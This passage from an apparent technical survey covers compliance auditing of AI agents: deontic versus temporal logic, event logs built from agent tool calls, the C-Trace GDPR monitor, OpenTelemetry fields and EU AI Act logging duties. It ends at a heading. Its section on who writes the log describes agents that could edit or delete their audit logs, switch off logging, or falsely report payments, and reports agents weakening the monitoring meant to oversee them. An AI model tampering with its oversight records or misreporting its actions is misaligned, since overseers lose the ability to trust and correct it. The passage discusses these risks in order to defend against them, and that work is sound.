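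1. A violation doesn't cancel the norm. A company that made good its violation still violated a prohibition that was in force.
2. The same act can't be both forbidden and permitted. The company was therefore never permitted to collect personal information, even though destroying it excused the collection.
3. Section 3 depends on that permission. The company therefore had no right to collect medical information, and nothing in the Act excuses this.
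4. In temporal logic, the natural translation of a prohibition is "never". A permission is the absence of a prohibition, so its natural translation is "not never", which means "eventually".
5. With these translations, the company's conduct satisfies every formula, so a checker would pass it.

The first three steps give these outcomes for the whole Act:

| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| There is a court order. | compliant, whatever the company collects |
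| There is no order, and the company collects nothing. | compliant |
| There is no order, and the company collects only personal information and destroys it unread. | weakly compliant |
| There is no order, and the company collects personal information and doesn't destroy it. | not compliant |
| There is no order, and the company collects medical information. | not compliant |

Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, about the scenario, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical" validation, but the wording of section 3 is hard to read any other way.

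The disputed part is the translation. With ¬ for "not", ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always", it consists of four formulas:

- **N1:** ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed)
- **N2:** order → ◇personal
- **N3:** □¬personal → □¬medical
- **N4:** ◇personal → ◇medical

In N1, the symbol ⊗ has a purely temporal meaning. The formula in brackets holds if the company never collects personal information, or if it does and the information is then destroyed.

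The company collects both kinds of information at the first step and destroys the personal information at the second. N1 holds because the company destroys the personal information, and N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 applies only to companies that never collect personal information, so it holds. N4 holds because the company collects both kinds. All four formulas are true, although the company broke section 3.

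N3 is wrong because it tests whether the company collects personal information, while section 3 depends on whether the company is permitted to collect it. Under N3, a company that breaks section 1 escapes the prohibition in section 3.

The formulas also raise false alarms. Under N2, a company that obtains a court order and never uses it is in breach. Under N4, a company with an order that collects only personal information is in breach because it didn't collect medical information. Governatori notes that N3 and N4 together make the two kinds of collection equivalent and considers this harmless for his purpose, but it would be a serious fault in an audit. In the refund example, the same translation would turn "after approval, the agent may pay" into "after approval, the agent eventually pays". A run would then fail the audit if the customer withdrew the request after approval and the agent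 never paid.

Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, used a similar example against business process compliance frameworks based on temporal logic.

### Replies from temporal logic

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies with the translation. "Permitted" and "will eventually happen" mean different things, so a formula that confuses them will naturally give wrong answers. They leave permission out of the formulas and describe the three outcomes directly:

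| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(order or (¬personal and ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | ◇(¬order and personal) and □(¬order and personal → ◇destroyed) and □(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | ◇(¬order and (medical or (personal and ¬◇destroyed))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The company's conduct is violating because it collected medical information without an order. The same method works for the refund policy. T4 is weakly compliant because it contains a large payment without earlier approval, but a reversal follows every such payment. Temporal logic can therefore express the graded verdict if the auditor uses three formulas instead of one.

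De Giacomo and colleagues build compensation into the logic, using formulas that refer to the verdicts on other formulas. Their simplest version requires the compensating rule to hold if R2 is permanently violated, but it also accepts a compensating act that comes before the violation. In the trace I L V P N, the agent reverses an older payment and then pays 800 euros without approval, and the earlier reversal would count as compensation. They therefore add a reactive version, in which the compensating rule must hold after the moment of violation. T4 satisfies this formula but still violates R2, and the two verdicts together amount to weak compliance.

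They can also express priorities between conflicting rules. If R3 conflicts with a limit of one notification per case, as it does for the refund paid in two instalments, the retailer could add a formula stating that R3 must hold whenever the agent can't satisfy both rules.

Governatori anticipated part of this. He concedes that his example defeats only one particular translation, and that somebody could work out which runs are lawful and write formulas to match. He considers that approach useless, because people would have to do the legal reasoning first and would then learn nothing new from the check.

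That claim is too strong. Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the Act, and an auditor can apply them to any number of unexamined runs. Each result is informative, as it is for R2.

But Governatori is right that somebody has already done some of the reasoning. Section 3 refers to permission to collect personal information, while the formulas refer to a court order. If Parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent as well, section 3 would extend to those cases without rewording, but the formulas would need consent added wherever they mention an order. The analyst could reduce this work by defining "permitted" once as "order or consent", so the extra work is an inconvenience and doesn't prove that temporal logic is inadequate. The inconvenience is minor for a policy of five rules but grows when a regulation has many exceptions that depend on each other.

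Governatori points out that his paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, which treats an act as permitted if it occurs in at least one legal state. If a compensated violation leads to a state that still counts as legal, the logic treats the violation itself as permitted.

### How Regorous works

Regorous is a compliance checker that Governatori built to do this legal reasoning by program. Its rule language, FCL, combines defeasible logic, which handles exceptions, with a deontic logic of violations, which handles compensation. R2 and R4 could look like this:

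- **r1:** always ⇒ must not make a large payment ⊗ must reverse it
- **r2:** the manager has approved ⇒ may make a large payment
- **Priority:** r2 overrides r1.

A rule can also have a permission as its condition. In one of Governatori's examples, a restaurant that is permitted to sell alcohol must display its licence or pay a fine. Section 3 of the Privacy Act can be written the same way, as "may collect personal information ⇒ may collect medical information". Collecting personal information illegally doesn't create the permission, so the paradox doesn't arise.

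Regorous needs a set of such rules and a process model in which somebody has annotated each task with its effects. For example, the task "pay refund" might have the effect "large payment made". The program generates the model's traces and goes through each one step by step:

1. It adds the effects of the current task to the known facts, replacing any that they contradict.
2. It works out which obligations now come into force.
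3. It adds them to the obligations still open from earlier steps.
4. It determines which obligations the trace has fulfilled, which it has violated and which are pending, and whether later acts have compensated for the violations.

In T4, the prohibition in r1 is in force when the agent pays, because no approval has overridden it. The payment violates the prohibition and creates an obligation to reverse it, which the agent fulfils at the next step. In the late-approval trace I L P A N, r2 applies only after the violation. The approval would permit a later payment, but it doesn't excuse the earlier one, and the obligation to reverse that payment remains open.

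Governatori tested Regorous with a company subject to the telecommunications code. People translated about 100 provisions by hand into 176 rules, 33 of which only defined terms. The company had no formal process models, so its experts helped draw them. Regorous found breaches of the new code, including some the company's analysts hadn't known about. The largest of the six final models had 41 tasks and took about 40 seconds to check on a laptop. The test shows that the method can handle a real regulation, but Governatori gives no figures for missed violations or false alarms.

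Regorous can work without a process model, which matters more for AI agents. Governatori describes how it could instead annotate the events in a log and replay each case, or report the obligations in force after each event of a running case. The test used process models, so log-based checking remains a proposal. It would also miss store credit that nobody had annotated as a payment.

Writing the rules takes the most effort. Amantea and colleagues also translated the GDPR provisions by hand. They describe this step as the most crucial for companies and the hardest to automate, because it involves interpreting the law. Once written, the same rules can apply to several processes. In the hospital, the legal department could maintain the rules while other departments maintained their process models.

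### Framed autonomy

BPM researchers have begun to apply deontic ideas to AI agents. *Agentic Business Process Management: A Research Manifesto* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations manage agents through framed autonomy, in which an agent decides freely within a frame of rules, restrictions and regulations.

The manifesto distinguishes operational frames, which specify how to do the work (as a process model does), from normative frames, which specify what the agent must, may and must not do. In its example, an agent that handles student assignments must reject any that arrive after the deadline, which is a normative requirement. An operational frame could add that the agent must retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in a database, and then email the student about the rejection. The manifesto suggests replacing these three steps with a single prohibition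 on deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then choose whether to send the email or update the database first.

Normative frames give the agent more freedom in this example, but some of that freedom comes from dropping requirements, not from expressing them more flexibly. An agent that rejects the assignment and never deletes it satisfies the prohibition, even if it never contacts the student or records anything. To keep the old guarantees without fixing the order, the university would need two achievement obligations, one to inform the student and one to record the rejection.

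The two frames also overlap, because a process model contains norms too. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026) describes work by Natschläger that derives norms directly from process diagrams. A task on every path implies an obligation, a task on only one branch of a choice implies a permission, and a task that a role can't reach implies a prohibition for that role. On this reading, the retailer's path I, L, A, P, N makes looking up the order as obligatory as obtaining approval. The model doesn't separate steps that the policy requires from steps that the designer chose for convenience.

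This is the best argument for using normative frames to audit agents. Like declarative constraints, they pass T3 but still fail T2. They have less of an advantage as instructions for agents. Vasudevan and colleagues found that giving agents a verified route greatly increased the share of runs that succeeded without a violation. A retailer could give its agent a recommended route and still audit it only against the norms.

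By default, a normative frame also permits anything it doesn't mention. If an agent has access to powerful tools, the retailer may prefer to forbid all tools by default and explicitly permit some, as G1 and G2 do for personal data.

The manifesto presents no experiment comparing the two kinds of frame and calls for empirical research to test its assumptions. It also deliberately leaves the implementation open. Among the things it doesn't settle are:

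- the language in which organisations should write frames, although it suggests adding deontic notions to DECLARE
- how to enforce frames in the software that large organisations already use
- how to reward agents for staying within a frame
- who is liable for a harmful outcome: the developer, the organisation that set the frame, or the provider of the model

Some of the manifesto's suggestions could weaken the frame. It proposes inferring norms from the traces of well-behaved agents, which is as circular as mining a process model from compliant runs. It also says consistently effective adaptations could become part of the process model and hence of the agent's frame. If skipping the manager's approval consistently made refunds faster, that shortcut would be a candidate. The manifesto does call for human oversight of such changes, and that oversight would have to be strict for norms like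 R2.

The manifesto also doesn't explain what should follow a breach. It builds on an earlier paper, *Autonomy in Business Process Execution* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025), which calls for agents to be able to justify exceptional violations but doesn't define what would count as a justification.

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* mathematically defines an agent as responsible for a breach if none of its allowed strategies can explain its actions so far. The cause is the agent's last move before those strategies ran out. Building a check for this can take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but checking a run then takes time proportional to the run's length.

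This framework has no obligations, permissions or compensation, so it can't classify T4 differently from both T1 and T2. If the allowed strategies exclude unapproved payments, T4 is in breach from the payment onwards, like T2, and the reversal doesn't change that. If they include paying and then reversing the payment, T4 is as compliant as T1.

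## Making an event log from an agent's activity

All of these checks start from letters such as I, L and P, which somebody has to derive from raw records. The verdict can depend on how they do it. Suppose the agent's software has logged this run:

| Time | Request by the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | check the identity of customer 17 | match |
| 10:01 | look up order 4411 | one item, 800 euros |
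| 10:02 | ask the manager to approve the refund | pending |
| 10:04 | pay 800 euros | timeout |
| 10:05 | pay 800 euros | paid |
| 10:06 | tell the customer about the refund | sent |

A program that turns every request into an event produces I L A P P N, which satisfies R2. A program that counts only confirmed successes produces I L P N, which is T2 and violates R2. Counting only successes fits the definitions of the refund example, but it could still give the wrong verdict. The manager may have approved at 10:03 in a separate approval system, in which case the agent complied and the log is missing an event. The timeout also doesn't show whether the first payment went through, so the customer may have received 1,600 euros.

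Logging formats also differ in what they treat as one step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling tool that reads six formats. Some nest steps inside each other, so that an agent's turn contains its tool calls, while others have only a flat list of messages. A program that converted both a turn and the payment inside it into P would count two payments where the agent made one. Huang and colleagues avoid this by not labelling steps that contain finer ones.

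Steps can also be too coarse. In one of their examples, a team of agents answered a trivia question correctly after eight wasted rounds of searching. The searches appeared within the text of the agents' replies, so a log with one event per reply would not have listed them as events, and a rule limiting searches could not have been checked against it.

### Naming an action

A tool called "pay refund" has one meaning, so its name can serve as the activity. But when an agent uses a command line, the log may show only that it ran a script called cleanup.py, which could delete temporary files or send money. When it uses a web browser, the log may show a click at certain coordinates, and whether that click confirmed a refund or closed a window depends on what was on the screen.

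An analyst can add detail, such as the text of the script or the label on the button. This helps a person reviewing a single run, but a program needs patterns that recognise every way of paying. An agent with a command line might call the payment service, change a balance in the database or upload a transfer file to the bank, and each route needs its own pattern.

An action is usually easier to name where it takes effect. If all the retailer's payments go through one service, that service can log a P for each one, whether the agent used a tool, a script or a browser.

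Declarative rules reduce the work further, because only the actions they mention need names. But the retailer still has to recognise every payment, including store credit.

Language models can help with the naming. When Huang and colleagues had two models label the same six runs, the models agreed on 91% of 22 answers. The sample is very small, and two models can agree on a wrong label.

### Grouping events into cases

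So far, each run has handled exactly one refund. Now suppose that one run serves two customers, Anna and Ben, who each want 800 euros back:

| Event | Action | Customer | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Anna | |
| 2 | I | Ben | |
| 3 | L | Anna | F1 |
| 4 | L | Ben | F2 |
| 5 | A | | F1 |
| 6 | P | Anna | F1 |
| 7 | P | Ben | F2 |
| 8 | N | Anna | F1 |
| 9 | N | Ben | F2 |

The manager approved only Anna's refund. If the auditor treats the run as the case, the trace is I I L L A P P N N. This trace satisfies R2 because the one approval comes before both payments, so the auditor misses the unapproved payment to Ben.

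The opposite error occurs when several agents share a refund. A service agent might verify the customer, look up the order and obtain approval, then hand over to a payments agent that pays and notifies the customer. The service agent's run is I L A, and the payments agent's run is P N. If the runs are checked separately, the payments agent appears to have broken R1 and R2, although the refund as a whole was handled correctly.

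Fahland's point that extracting a log is a form of modelling applies here, since somebody has to choose the case. With agents, there may be no single choice that works for all the rules. BPM researchers have developed object-centric event logs for this situation. In such a log, an event can refer to any number of objects instead of belonging to one case. Each object has a type, such as customer, order, refund or agent. The table above is a small object-centric log with two types of object.

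To check a rule, a program can pick a type and collect the events for each object of that type:

| Object | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund F1 | L A P N | satisfies R2 |
| Refund F2 | L P N | violates R2 |
| Customer Anna | I L P N | satisfies R1 |
| Customer Ben | I L P N | satisfies R1 |

The program should check R2 on the refund traces and R1 on the customer traces. If it checked R1 on the refund traces, it would report two false violations, because the identity checks refer to customers, not refunds. The log can also record relations between objects, for example that F1 is Anna's refund. A rule can then require an identity check of the refund's customer, so the program doesn't have to split the log for R1.

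Splitting an object-centric log into ordinary traces is known to duplicate some events and drop others. If the agent had paid both refunds in one transfer of 1,600 euros, that event would appear in the traces of both F1 and F2, and an auditor who added up the payments across traces would get 3,200 euros. Events that refer to no object of the chosen type disappear, as the identity checks did. The program should therefore calculate totals from the original log.

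An object-centric log also needs identifiers that different systems share. If the payments agent records only a transfer number, nothing connects its payment with the approval. Agent logs often have this gap. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, point out that logs ordered by time don't show which action used which earlier result. Their program reconstructs the connections. It links the result of call j to a later call i if

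K_j ∩ R_i ≠ ∅ and j < i,

where K_j is the set of identifiers in the result, such as file names or record numbers, and R_i is the set of identifiers in the later call's arguments.

When no identifier matches, the program looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values, and stores the resulting links only as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph. Wu and colleagues keep exact links, candidates and the model's edits distinct, which is essential for an audit. For example, if the manager approved one 800-euro refund and the agent paid another, matching by amount would connect the two and make a violation of R2 look like compliance. The researchers have marked 234 links by hand in ten traces to test the method, but have not yet published a full evaluation.

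### Who acted, and on whose authority

R2 requires a manager's approval, but a log entry with the result "approved" doesn't establish that a manager gave it. The agent might have access to the manager's account, or the request might have gone to a supervising agent that answered on the manager's behalf. If the retailer allows agents to approve refunds, it should decide whether two copies of the same language model count as independent.

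Delegation makes attribution harder. Suppose the customer asks the service agent for a refund, the service agent instructs the payments agent, and the payments agent pays with the retailer's general account. The bank's record then shows only the retailer. The payments agent's log shows which program made the payment, but not whether the service agent was allowed to request it. To answer that, each event would have to include:

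- the agent that acted and its version
- the account whose access rights it used
- the request or approval on which it relied

The version matters because a retailer may replace the language model or the prompt between two runs. If violations of R2 began on a certain day, an auditor could use the version to check whether they coincided with a change to the agent. In the experiment by Fournier and colleagues, attribution also revealed that the manager was doing its own calculations.

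### Actions missing from the log

An agent can have effects that its tool log doesn't contain. A script that the agent starts at noon may send a payment at midnight, after the run has ended. The agent may also act through words alone. If it writes to a customer, "We will refund you 800 euros by Friday", it has made a promise, but the tool log contains no payment or approval. Or it may tell the customer that it has paid when it never called the payment tool.

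The effect of a missing event on the verdict depends on its role in the rule. A missing approval causes a false alarm under R2, and a missing notification causes one under R3. A missing payment hides a violation of either rule. Operators are likely to notice false alarms, because somebody investigates them and finds the approval or notification, but nobody investigates a payment that isn't in the log. The retailer should therefore take most care to record the events that activate its rules, such as payments.

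The retailer can test for gaps by comparing the log with records that the agent doesn't produce. Every refund on the bank statement should match one P in the log, and a refund without a match came from an unlogged route. This works well for money because banks keep their own accounts, but there may be no second record of what the agent read or what it told a customer by telephone.

To log a message, a program has to read the text and decide what the agent did by writing it. Naming the event therefore requires interpretation, and auditors can measure how much less accurate the compliance verdicts become when the interpretation is wrong.

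### C-Trace

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, provide such a measurement. Their system, C-Trace, checks whether an agent complies with four GDPR principles while the agent is running. They use existing methods for the checking and regard converting conversations into events as their main contribution.

C-Trace has six kinds of event:

- a message from the user
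- a message from the agent
- a tool call
- the result of a tool call
- a consent
- a request to erase data

The monitor labels an event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as email address, date of birth or health, and the purposes it serves, such as support or marketing. A program finds the categories by searching the message or the arguments of the tool call. The purposes come from a list that assigns a purpose to each tool, plus any purpose the user mentions in the request.

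The operator also writes a policy that declares the allowed purposes and the data categories necessary for each. In the shop example, support may use the email address and the order number, and marketing may use only the email address. Let C(e) be the categories of event e and Π(e) its purposes. The four predicates are:

| Principle | Condition for every event e |
|---|---|
| Consent | If C(e) is not empty, each purpose in Π(e) needs an earlier consent event for that purpose, unless it counts as a legitimate interest. |
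| Purpose limitation | Every purpose in Π(e) is among the declared purposes. |
| Data minimisation | If e is a tool call, every category in C(e) is necessary for at least one purpose in Π(e). |
| Erasure | If a person has requested erasure before e, then e does not disclose that person's identifier. |

"Legitimate interest" is a ground on which the GDPR permits some processing without consent, and the shop's policy treats support as such a case.

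In the worked example of a violation, the agent looks up a customer and issues a refund. The customer then claims to have agreed to marketing the day before and asks to be signed up, so the agent calls the tool for marketing emails. This call has the category "email" and the purpose "marketing". Three of the predicates hold, because marketing is a declared purpose, an email address is necessary for it, and nobody has requested erasure. But the trace contains no consent event for marketing, so the monitor blocks the call and records which predicate failed, at which event and for which data.

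The verdict depends on how the program logs the customer's message. It logs a user message, because only the shop's own opt-in mechanism can create a consent event. If the program had logged the customer's claim as consent, the email would have passed. For erasure, however, a clear request in the conversation is enough to create the event. Both rules protect the customer when the text is the only evidence.

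As written, the consent condition also doesn't require the consent to come from the person whose data the agent uses. This is harmless in a session with one customer, but in the run with Anna and Ben, Anna's consent would satisfy the condition for Ben's data. The condition also accepts consent that the customer has since withdrawn.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on agents for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. They used ordinary requests and hostile ones meant to provoke each kind of violation, and configured the agents not to refuse. A separate program decided whether a violation had got past the monitor. Without the monitor, the agents committed the intended violation in between none and all of the hostile dialogues, depending on the setting. With the monitor and perfect labels, no violation got through and no ordinary request was blocked.

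This perfect score follows almost automatically once the labels are right, because the program that measured success used the same labelled trace and policy as the system being tested. The comparison with simpler filters is more informative. Microsoft's Presidio, which recognises personal data in single messages, stopped much of the excessive data collection but almost none of the consent violations, since a single message doesn't show whether the customer agreed earlier.

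The researchers then added errors to the category labels in two separate tests. They dropped a share of the labels to see how many real violations the monitor missed, and they added wrong labels to see how often it objected to an ordinary dialogue. The ranges cover the four agents:

| Share of labels affected | Consent missed | Purpose limitation missed | Minimisation missed | Erasure missed | False positives |
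|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

With 10% noise, attacks succeeded at most 12% of the time and the false positive rate was at most 16%. A 16% rate would be a heavy burden for a service that gets mostly harmless requests.

In the worked violation, if the program fails to label the email address, C(e) is empty and the consent condition no longer applies, so the monitor misses the violation. The event has only one label, so with a 10% chance of losing it, the monitor should miss about one violation in ten, which is close to the measured rates. The rates for minimisation are lower because a tool call with two unnecessary categories goes undetected only if the program misses both.

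Random errors probably do less harm than real ones. A program that doesn't recognise a certain way of writing addresses will miss every address in that form, rather than one in ten. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't reproduce all the failures of a real classifier.

The test also did not change the purpose labels, which explains the zeros for purpose limitation. Yet these may be the hardest labels to get right. Suppose the agent adds an advertisement to a message about a refund. The notification tool has the purpose "support", and the customer never mentioned marketing, so the event is labelled only "support" and needs no consent. When the researchers asked a language model to judge 251 violations from the text of the GDPR, it agreed with their program on all the erasure cases but only 71% of the consent cases. They attribute the disagreements to real ambiguity about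 when reusing a support channel requires consent.

Kahani and colleagues also wrote the policy in three languages, and the versions agreed on all 400 traces in one test and all 720 in another. This is good evidence that they implemented the rules correctly, but it doesn't show whether the labels were right, because all three versions received the same ones.

### What OpenTelemetry records

An auditor usually has to work with whatever the developers chose to log. Many of them use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity. Its conventions for AI describe a tool call in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and the start of an agent's work in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The table compares them with what the refund policy needs:

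| Needed for the audit | Field in OpenTelemetry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which action the agent took | tool name | recommended |
| The amount and the order number | arguments of the tool call | only if the developer opts in |
| Whether the customer passed the identity check and the manager approved | result of the tool call | only if the developer opts in |
| What the agent told the customer | output messages | only if the developer opts in |
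| Which events belong together | conversation identifier | when available |
| Which agent acted | agent identifier, name and version | when available |
| Who authorised the action | none | |

With the default settings, an auditor couldn't check R2. The log would show the payment and the request for approval, but not the amount or the manager's answer. A refusal would look the same as an approval, because the tool runs without error in both cases. The conversation identifier doesn't solve the problem of Anna and Ben either, since it identifies a conversation and not a refund.

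These defaults are sensible because, as OpenTelemetry warns, arguments, results and messages may contain sensitive information, and storing them can be expensive and can conflict with regulations. For live systems where this is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the log. An auditor would then need access to both the log and the stored content.

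The gap in the last row is harder to close. The full list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* covers the model, its settings, the tools and the number of tokens used, but not the person on whose authority the agent acted. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* observes that this suits a developer tracing a fault to a particular build, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent and within what limits. The retailer can add its own fields, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

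Completeness also depends on the developers, because automatic logging doesn't cover every tool and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to log the remaining calls by hand. The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, and had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August.

### Who writes the log

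A complete log is of little use if the agent can change it. The risk is greatest when the agent writes the record itself, for example by summarising its actions at the end of a run. If the agent has wrongly concluded that it obtained approval, the summary will include that approval. Having another language model write the record from the conversation avoids self-reporting, but the record can still contain errors.

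C-Trace creates its event log with ordinary software, a monitor that sits between the agent and its tools. The monitor writes every event to an audit log, including the calls it blocks, and keeps a separate trace of only the events it allowed, which it uses for later checks. An auditor needs both records to see what the agent did and what it attempted. An auditor who ignored the difference would count a blocked email as a violation.

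C-Trace's log is append-only, meaning the monitor adds entries and never changes old ones. But the monitor runs in the same process as the software that operates the agent. If the agent had command-line access to the log file, it could edit or delete the file without going through the monitor. It could also switch off the logging. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

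The basic protection is to keep the log on a system to which the agent has no write access. A hash chain can then make later changes detectable. A hash function H calculates a short code from any text, and it is practically impossible to find another text with the same code. Each entry e_i gets the code

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i),

which depends on the entry and on the previous code. If somebody deletes the payment from T2, the codes no longer match from that point on.

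Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate all the codes, so the retailer has to copy the latest code regularly to a place that the agent can't reach. Sending it to the auditor would be better still, because the retailer may also have a motive to remove an unapproved payment from the log. A hash chain can't reveal a payment that was never logged, so the retailer still has to compare the log with the bank statement.

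### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. A refund agent would probably not be one of them, but a similar agent that decided on loans could be. Three articles matter here:

- **Article 12:** High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, the logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale and to monitor its operation.
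- **Article 19:** Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
- **Article 26:** Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must monitor its operation and also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

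None of these duties applies as of December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas notes in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

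Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Operators often replace the language model inside an existing agent, so it could become important whether this counts as a significant change.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act specifies which data to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 12 requires those logs to include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

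*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls would not be enough for compliance where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, faulty delegation and a lack of actual oversight, which such logs don't capture. This is one interpretation of Article 12, which is broadly worded and which no regulator or court has yet applied. But the interpretation fits the refund example, where the approval is the most important event and the one most likely to happen outside the agent's software.

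The retention period could also be too short for some audits. If a customer complains about a loan decision after eight months, the logs may be gone. Operators can't always keep them longer, because the logs contain personal data, and Articles 19 and 26 both let other laws, in particular data protection law, override their retention periods. An operator may therefore have to delete part of the record that an auditor would later want to see.

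## Turning written policies and laws into checks

Policies are usually written as prose rather than as numbered rules. The retailer's handbook might contain the sentence "Refunds over 500 euros need a manager's sign-off" in the middle of a page about customer care. Somebody has to turn this sentence into R2 before a program can check it, and their choices can change the result of the check.

### From a sentence to a verdict

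The work has five steps:

1. Find the rule. The auditor separates requirements from advice and background. "Need" expresses an obligation, whereas "staff should try to reply within a day" may only be a goal.
2. Fix its scope and exceptions. The auditor asks the retailer whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole refund, whether store credit counts, and whether some refunds are exempt, such as those for recalled goods.
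3. Link its words to events. A refund becomes P. A sign-off becomes A, provided that the person who approved was a manager at the time.
4. Choose a check. A formal check evaluates a formula on the log. A judged check asks a person or a language model whether the run followed the rule.
5. Record the version. The auditor stores the original sentence, its translation, the translator's name and the dates between which the rule applies.

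These steps are easy to apply to R2. Once the retailer has answered the questions in step 2, a program can check the log against the formula, and any other program given the same formula and log will produce the same result.

Step 3 fails for R5, which requires refunds to be reasonable in the circumstances, because no event corresponds to "reasonable". Suppose a customer wants 800 euros back for a coat with a torn seam, five weeks after buying it. A program can check that the refund didn't exceed the price and that the purchase was recent enough. But someone has to judge whether the tear looks like a defect or like wear, and the photograph that would settle it may not be in the log. Someone also has to decide how much each of these facts counts. The program's checks can catch clearly unreasonable refunds, but a refund can pass all of them and still be unreasonable.

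Banks do this translation on a much larger scale. In *End-to-end, no-code business process compliance framework for the banking industry*, Adams, Augusto and colleagues describe a system for staff who can't program. The system suggests templates based on the written description of a control, a bank's term for a safeguard against a particular risk. The user links the control to that risk, picks an event log, and fills in the template from lists of the activities and values in the log. For example, if a credit check must come before an offer and different employees must do the two, the user needs one template for the order and another for the people.

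Picking activity names from the log prevents misspellings. A rule about a misspelt activity could hold in every case only because the log contains no activity by that name. The evaluation consisted of feedback from senior executives and two focus groups. This is some evidence that banks would welcome the system, but not that their staff would translate controls correctly with it.

Researchers have documented the translation step poorly. In all 58 studies that Klessascheck and Pufahl reviewed, people wrote the formal rules or process models by hand, and only 15 studies reported validating the result with experts or other stakeholders. Klessascheck and Pufahl recommend that studies state where each rule comes from, how it relates to the process, who formalised it, why they did it that way, and why the formal version is valid. An auditor of AI agents could record the same information in step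 5. If 40 runs fail R2, these records would help the retailer work out whether the agent or the translation is at fault.

### Which rules existing methods can check

Grohs and colleagues developed a taxonomy of the regulations that business processes have to follow. They collected 91 regulations from the research literature and another 41 from interviews with 11 people experienced in purchasing. The taxonomy has four dimensions:

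| Dimension | Possible values | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Process perspective | order of activities, data, time, people and other resources, or several of these | several |
| Business perspective | operational (each case), tactical (the process as a whole) or strategic (the business around it) | operational |
| Type | law, standard (the organisation imposes it on itself) or guideline (an outside recommendation) | standard |
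| Domain | one industry or several | several |

A requirement's business perspective, which can be operational, tactical or strategic, determines what data an auditor needs. A second signature on every purchase is an operational requirement, so an auditor can check it with a single trace. A separate procedure for foreign purchases is tactical and requires the whole log. A climate target is strategic, and most of the evidence for it lies outside the process. The business perspective was also the hardest dimension to apply. Two groups of three experts classified four new regulations and disagreed about the business perspective of two.

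Conformance methods have mostly dealt with operational rules. Grohs and colleagues found 66 regulations that researchers had checked with such methods. Of these, 42 could be checked without first splitting them into smaller rules, and 39 of those 42 were operational. Only 13 of the 66 were laws. In the interviews, by contrast, 19 of the 41 regulations were laws and 16 were strategic.

The interviews also revealed six practical needs. Existing methods meet two of them, since they can combine several process perspectives in one rule and can test specific data values. They only partly meet the other four:

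- making abstract strategic regulations concrete enough to check
- deciding which regulation takes priority
- choosing the right version of a process for each case (one company had 16 models for purchasing alone)
- following objects, such as suppliers, across several processes

Priorities matter when a company can't obey every rule. Suppose it must not depend on a single supplier and must not buy from blacklisted ones. If only two suppliers sell a part and one is on the blacklist, the company has to break one of the rules.

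Klessascheck and Pufahl compared 41 studies that presented themselves as conformance checking with 17 that presented themselves as compliance checking. Most of the first group used full process models, while 15 of the 17 in the second group used declarative rules. The table shows how many studies covered each perspective:

| Perspective | Conformance checking | Compliance checking |
|---|---|---|
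| Order of activities | 41 of 41 | 17 of 17 |
| Data | 24 of 41 | 15 of 17 |
| Time | 14 of 41 | 12 of 17 |
| People and other resources | 14 of 41 | 8 of 17 |

These figures show what researchers chose to check, so they are only a rough guide to what the methods can do. Still, they suggest that declarative rules are the more natural choice for something like R2, which combines an order with an amount and an approver.

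Neither the taxonomy nor the review classifies rules by how much judgement they require. R5 counts as operational, like R2, because it applies to each refund separately, but it is far harder to check. That distinction may be the most important one for AI agents, because operators write their policies in ordinary language and a language model will act on a vague instruction without anyone having to make it precise.

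### Translation by language models

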